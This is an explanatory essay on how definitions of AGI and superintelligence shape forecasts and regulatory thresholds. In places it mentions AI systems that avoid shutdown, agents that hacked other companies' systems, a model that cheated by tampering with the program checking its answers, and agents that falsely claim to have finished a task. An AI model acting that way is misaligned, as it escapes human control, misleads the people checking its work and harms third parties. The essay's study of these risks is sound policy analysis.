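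The definition of harm affected the forecasts as much as the definition of AI did. The groups' final estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population and very low well-being, their estimates were 30% and 40%. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. That difference in timing still matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do this decade.

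The two groups' forecasts changed little after eight weeks of argument. The worried group's median estimate of catastrophe fell by five percentage points and the sceptics' rose by 0.02 points, and many participants said the arguments weren't the reason for their changes. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would be somewhat less worried if no such ability had appeared by 2030.

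Even so, participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many commonly debated AI abilities were weak cruxes. The two groups also mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's top questions were about alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend), while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power.

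The 22 forecasters were chosen because they disagreed, so their views don't represent those of experts in general, and their forecasts are more than three years old. But they show that agreeing on a definition may barely reduce a dispute. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and feared that humanity would fare no better against something more intelligent.

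### War games

There is much less evidence that the threshold affects advice. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in war games RAND ran in 2024 had to make policy for a world with AGI, and that their recommendations "varied dramatically" with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The review cites an after-action report by Predd, Chessen and Smith, but describes the result in one sentence and gives no numbers.

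The result is plausible. A participant who thinks of AGI as a very capable office worker will probably propose retraining schemes, and one who thinks of a machine that can improve itself will probably propose controls on laboratories. But the participants seem to have used their own definitions. Someone who already favoured strict controls may also have imagined a more dangerous machine, in which case the definition didn't produce the advice. Lead time also varied, and it could have a large effect on its own, since a minister with ten years to prepare has more options than one with six months. A cleaner test would give every team the same scenario and deadline, and assign the definitions at random.

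Forecasts alone don't determine advice either. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers said which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, although all of them had answered a survey with the same definitions. Yet 72% wanted more research on AI safety, including many who disagreed about the pace.

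### A definition both sides accepted

Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk with the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid progress. The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Both camps use the same threshold, "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches top humans at almost everything. They expect AI below that threshold to spread gradually through the economy. If AI automates one part of a job, people will move to another part, and something else will hold up the work.

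They also agreed on two predictions that sound contradictory. They thought AI might, by 2027 or 2028, match or beat experts on every capability benchmark the leading companies were then using, and even on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's scores on that test in September 2026 suggest they were right to take the possibility seriously. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight, but won't book one to London by mistake and then claim to have done the job.

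Because the two camps agreed on the threshold, they could state their differences in years. In the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives 2030 as his median date for strong AGI, and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland give 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon. They think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, because doing well on a benchmark is a poor guide to doing the job it imitates. Both camps accept that AI does better on benchmarks than at useful work, but they disagree about how much better.

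Much of the two camps' policy advice applies on either timetable. Both want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both also think a secret burst of rapid AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous, though only one considers it likely.

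This consensus partly depends on where they set the threshold. They disagree mostly about the world after strong AGI, so they could more easily agree about the world before it. The threshold is also less firm than it looks, since the AI Futures Project writers add in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat earlier.

Once AI passes the threshold, the two camps disagree about control again. Both say that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, but only Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to remain useful once AI is far more capable. A government that accepted every shared recommendation in the essay would still have to decide how much to rely on those controls if strong AGI arrived.

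Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The two camps are now working together on measurements that could show in advance which future is coming.

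## Setting thresholds that risk decisions can use

A shared definition of strong AGI helped two opposed camps find out where they disagreed. A government needs a more specific definition because it has to decide when to inspect a laboratory, restrict a model or stop a company from training one. If a law applied to "godlike AI", inspectors would have to guess which systems it covered, and they would have to guess almost as much under most definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

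### What a usable threshold needs

Suppose a town evacuates whenever an upstream gauge shows that the river has risen above four metres. Anyone can read the gauge, and nobody can make the river look lower than it is. Records of past floods show that the town's streets flood when the river reaches four metres at the gauge. The water takes several hours to reach the town, so people have time to leave.

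A good threshold for AI needs the same four properties. People must be able to observe when a system crosses it, the crossing must come early enough to prevent the harm, and the threshold must be linked to a particular harm and hard to game. Setting such a threshold is harder for AI than for a river because most of the feared harms have never happened, so there are few records to link a measurement to a disaster. Companies can also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold.

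Some responses need more warning than others. A company can cut off access to a model within hours, but retraining a workforce takes years. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend different triggers for different policies. They would base safety measures on what AI systems can do, and workforce policy on observed effects such as lost jobs. They think investment in innovation should continue without a trigger.

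A measurement taken long before a disaster leaves plenty of time to act, but it is often hard to tell whether it points to harm. By the time the link to harm is obvious, there may be little anyone can still do.

### Training compute

The earliest thing a regulator can measure is what goes into a system. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is

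training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict enough to rule out new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from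 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. People could go on using existing models.

Inspectors could enforce these limits because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about two weeks, but would take about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24.

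Compute does well on observability and early warning because inspectors can count chips before a developer finishes training, but its link to harm is weak. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system, so they set their limit low. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a bill in the US Congress would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's limit. There is no record of past disasters from which to judge which figure is better.

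A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If developers halved the operations needed for a given capability every year, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after five years what takes 3.2 × 10^25 today. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition revise the limits and would restrict research that makes training more efficient. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, because satellites and customs officers can help find chips, but a new algorithm can be sent by email. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research.

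High compute is a better reason to inspect a system than to declare it dangerous. Inspecting a harmless model wastes a modest amount of money, but an inspector who never looks at small models could miss a dangerous one.

### Dangerous capabilities

Testers can also look at what a finished or half-finished system can do. The most important current case is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI assigned to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The 2025 edition of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, reserved this level for models that could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

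This is much more closely linked to harm than a count of operations is, which helps developers choose a remedy. If people might use a model to break into computers, its developer can restrict who can use its hacking abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Capability tests give less warning than compute thresholds, because a developer has to build at least part of a model before anyone can test it. Damage can also occur before a company declares that a model has crossed a threshold. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that by the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Those incidents don't prove that the agents had reached OpenAI's Critical level, but they are a good reason to test models throughout development and contain them during the tests.

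Success on a capability test is also stronger evidence than failure. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, testers know that it can, but if it fails, they may have given it poor tools or too little time. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can exploit this by putting little effort into the tests.

Public tests also become less useful quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that test questions have leaked into training data and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. They recommend private tests under strict access controls, new questions every month, and evaluators who work outside the leading AI companies.

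OpenAI classified Astra itself, and a government can't count on every company to report bad news about its own product. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a partial improvement, a voluntary accord that six technology leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each company would bring in an independent auditor to assess whether its safeguards work. A company could do this and still let its own staff decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

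### Effects on the economy

A regulator could instead wait for effects on the economy or society. The best-known threshold of this type comes from a contract. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites a report on leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered to both companies because their agreement limited Microsoft's right to benefit from AGI.

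Fletcher and Khan point out that the contract's profit test is hazy, even though profit seems easy to observe. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI to "generate" the profit, or whether the AI would have to create new economic value. A company can also reduce its profit by spending more on research or charging less. They warn that the threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do, even if independent experts have to verify a claim of AGI.

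The profit test also has almost no link to danger. A harmless chatbot could earn $100 billion, while a model that was extremely good at hacking might earn little if its developer kept it from most customers.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a better economic test. As Fletcher and Khan explain it, an AI passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The weighting would make a large difference in an economy with 80 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 20 surgeons who earn $200,000 each. An AI that could replace every clerk would pass for 80% of the jobs but only 37.5% of the pay ($2.4 million out of $6.4 million), so it would fall short of Mann's threshold. Someone measuring the AI's economic value might accept that result,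 but a minister responsible for unemployment benefits would want a much earlier warning.

Economic thresholds work best for gradual harms that people can still reverse. If clerks start to lose their jobs, a government can use the early losses to plan for later ones. It could not prepare this way for a sudden attack on a power grid, because the first economic sign would be the blackout.

### Legal and political definitions

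Politicians and campaigners increasingly use the word "superintelligence" itself, and they define it in very different ways.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement in a draft bill on data centres. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is clear enough for a petition, but an inspector couldn't apply it without knowing which tasks to test.

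Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence in a similar way, as "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They use the definition to explain what their treaty is for, but no inspector would ever have to decide whether a system met it. The binding rules limit compute and restrict research, and they aim to stop development before companies build AGI that could automate AI research.

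The White House accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but neither IANS nor Hindustan Times reports that it defines the term. The omission does little harm because the one-page accord is voluntary and its commitments apply to companies that develop "frontier" models, whatever level those models have reached. If Congress made the commitments law, as the accord suggests it might, someone would have to decide which models count as frontier.

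President Trump's order of the same day, which renamed AI, uses the existing statutory definition. That definition, as printed in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A navigation app that recommends a route seems to qualify. Because so much software already meets the definition, it can't be used as a warning threshold.

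The proposal for a new definition was due by late November 2026, though Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't require anyone to publish it. The new definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, which Hindustan Times prints in full. That section praises systems that "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and nearly every other field. A definition based on it would probably be better at identifying useful AI than dangerous AI.

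In November Trump went further, saying that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies might challenge it as compelled speech. Such a rule could make company reports less informative. If every firm with a spam filter had to say that it used super intelligence, investors could no longer use the term to identify the few firms trying to build a superintelligence.

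Governments use different names for the subject. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, while Beijing's statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Diplomats can hold useful talks under two names, but they would have a problem if they signed an agreement to limit "super intelligence" and one side took that to mean all AI.

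The wording matters most in the bill that includes the 10^25 limit, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026, and it would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Published descriptions of the bill set two noticeably different bars:

- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". They also include AI that someone could easily modify to do so.
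- In the wording that Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes, the AI has to exceed human performance "across most domains".

An AI that matched good programmers, translators and accountants but surpassed none of them could be illegal under the summary's wording and legal under the other wording. Someone could argue that today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks. Borderline cases matter little in conversation, but here a jury might have to decide one to determine whether an engineer goes to prison.

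Both versions also cover AI that is capable of disempowering humanity. This part of the definition specifies the harm, and it would apply even to a large number of human-level AIs, which Karnofsky thinks could be enough to defeat us. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow the US government. Regulators would have to test for components of that ability, such as hacking or avoiding shutdown, and decide how many a system may have. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could inspect models before release and order dangerous ones to be disconnected from the internet, so it would at least have a chance to check for these abilities.

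The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It was still in committee in November, when, according to Landes, Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one, and they could then tighten the definition.

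An imprecise definition does less damage when its consequences are mild. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which a federal programme would assess advanced AI systems. The programme would pay particular attention to any that could work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. If officials interpreted this definition too broadly, they would mainly waste time testing ordinary software.

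| Type of threshold | Can people observe it? | Does it give warning? | Does it identify a harm? | Is it hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, by tracking chips | Yes, before training ends | Hardly | Partly, but better algorithms weaken it |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes, if the tests are good | Some, if testing starts early | Yes | Only with private tests and outside testers |
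| Economic effects | Yes, but often late | Only for gradual harms | Yes for lost jobs, no for sudden attacks | Profit is easy to shift, employment is harder |
| Legal definitions of superintelligence | Rarely, unless they specify a test | Depends on the test | Only if the wording names one | No, if the wording is loose |

No type of measurement does well on everything, but a regulator can combine them. Compute could determine which models get inspected, capability tests could determine which of those need restrictions, and economic data could reveal slow changes that nobody thought to test for. A legal definition would then only need to refer to those measurements.

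### What the scores leave open

Even a precise measurement requires judgement. In June 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI built before Astra. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the program that checks its answer. The estimate is lower if these runs count as failures than if they count as successes.

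The right way to count cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. An employer who wants a working program should count a cheat as a failure, because cheating doesn't produce one. Someone worried about losing control of AI has less reason to be reassured by the resulting low score, because a model that finds a way to cheat has shown a worrying skill and might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible.

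A policy could depend on whether cheating should count, which better data wouldn't settle. Sarma and colleagues want triggers to be concrete, and one of their examples is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. If "several weeks" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is far below the trigger at METR's estimate of 11.3 hours, just below it at 71 and well above it at 270. METR didn't consider these figures robust, and the two higher ones are mostly extrapolation because few of its tasks take people longer than a day.

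The ARC-AGI-3 test raises a similar problem. Astra scored 62.7% with a set-up that is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with one that includes features OpenAI designed to help the model manage information during long games. The foundation that runs the test uses the lower score to compare models, which is fair because a company's software tools could otherwise give it an advantage. A regulator who wanted to know what customers could do with Astra should pay more attention to the higher score, since customers have tools too. If a law took effect at 80%, whether it covered Astra would depend on the choice of set-up, which lawmakers might never have considered.

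A usable threshold therefore has to specify the set-up and the scoring rules as well as the number. It also helps to fix these before anyone sees the results, because a company that knows which rule would let it release a model will find it much easier to believe that rule is the right one.

### The costs of acting early and late

People who agree on the test, the scoring and the result may still disagree about when to act. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who could accept the same forecast but weigh security risks and the benefits of innovation differently. A simple model from decision theory shows how much their thresholds for acting can differ as a result.

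Suppose a government can either act now, for example by restricting a type of AI, or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the harm will happen if it does nothing, and assume for now that acting always prevents the harm. C_early is the loss from acting when the harm would not have happened, and C_late is the loss from doing nothing when the harm does happen.

1. If the government acts, its action turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_early.
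2. If it does nothing, the harm occurs with probability p, so the expected cost of a mistake is p × C_late.
3. Acting is better when (1 − p) × C_early < p × C_late.
4. Adding p × C_early to both sides gives C_early < p × (C_early + C_late), so the government should act when

p > C_early / (C_early + C_late)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| How many times as costly it is to fail to act as to act needlessly | Act if the probability of harm is above |
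|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

Two ministers could both accept a 5% chance that a new model will let criminals shut down a national hospital system, yet disagree about whether to restrict it. If one thinks that failing to restrict a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one, she should act at any probability above 1%. If the other thinks it would do only four times as much, perhaps because he expects the hospitals to recover quickly or the model to be very useful to doctors, he should wait until the probability exceeds 20%. Neither has misread the evidence, and more tests might not change either decision.

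Under this model, even a sceptical forecast can also justify action. The median sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. For someone who thought inaction 999 times as bad as a needless precaution, that figure would be just above the threshold for acting. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Hardly anyone would deny the one assumption the model needs to reach their conclusion, that extinction would be more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary halt.

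Critics of a halt can still object to the assumption that acting works. If it prevents the harm only a fraction e of the time, the rule becomes

p > C_early / (C_early + e × C_late)

For the minister with the ratio of 99, a restriction that works one time in ten raises the threshold from 1% to about 9%. So someone who greatly fears AI has a good reason to oppose a ban that other countries would ignore.

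The model also allows only one choice, between acting and doing nothing. A government can usually wait a few months, learn more and then act. Waiting is attractive if a reliable warning will come in time, but much less so if the warning might come too late or the response takes years to prepare. Governments can also take smaller steps. Scher and colleagues' draft sets its threshold for monitoring a hundred times lower than its threshold for a ban. This makes sense because needless monitoring does less harm than a needless ban, so monitoring is worth doing at a lower probability.

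Another omission is that an AI company bears much of the loss from a delayed release, while hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm from an attack. Even a company that is honest about its tests will therefore tend to choose a higher threshold than the hospitals and patients would. This is a strong argument against letting companies set their own thresholds.

The formula is least helpful when C_late is enormous. If we treat extinction as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and we should act against any imaginable route to extinction. But acting can also have terrible results. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could create openings for authoritarian rule, so C_early may include more than lost profits and delayed medicines. If both options carry some risk of catastrophe, we have to compare those risks rather than assume the answer by treating only one as infinitely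 bad.

The model also doesn't provide a value for p. Forecasters can't check their estimates of the chance of extinction against a record of earlier cases, and the costs are nearly as uncertain. The formula is most useful for finding out which of these numbers two people disagree about.

### Rewriting a warning

Nobody can put a probability or a cost on a sentence like this one:

> Godlike AI could destroy us unless we act soon.

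The participants in RAND's war games gave very different advice depending on how they defined AGI, and "godlike AI" leaves readers even more room to imagine different machines. A more useful version names the capability, who holds it, the date and the harm:

> By the end of 2030, an AI system that its developer can no longer shut down could break into the control systems of several national power grids without human help and leave at least ten million people without electricity for a month.

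This sentence is an illustration, not a forecast, and any of its details may be wrong. But engineers can test whether a model can break into a copy of a grid's control system, and developers can practise shutting the model down. Forecasters can give a probability for 2030, and governments can estimate what a month without electricity would cost. If the holder were a criminal gang that had stolen the model, the blackout would be just as bad, but the most urgent precaution would be protecting the model from theft.
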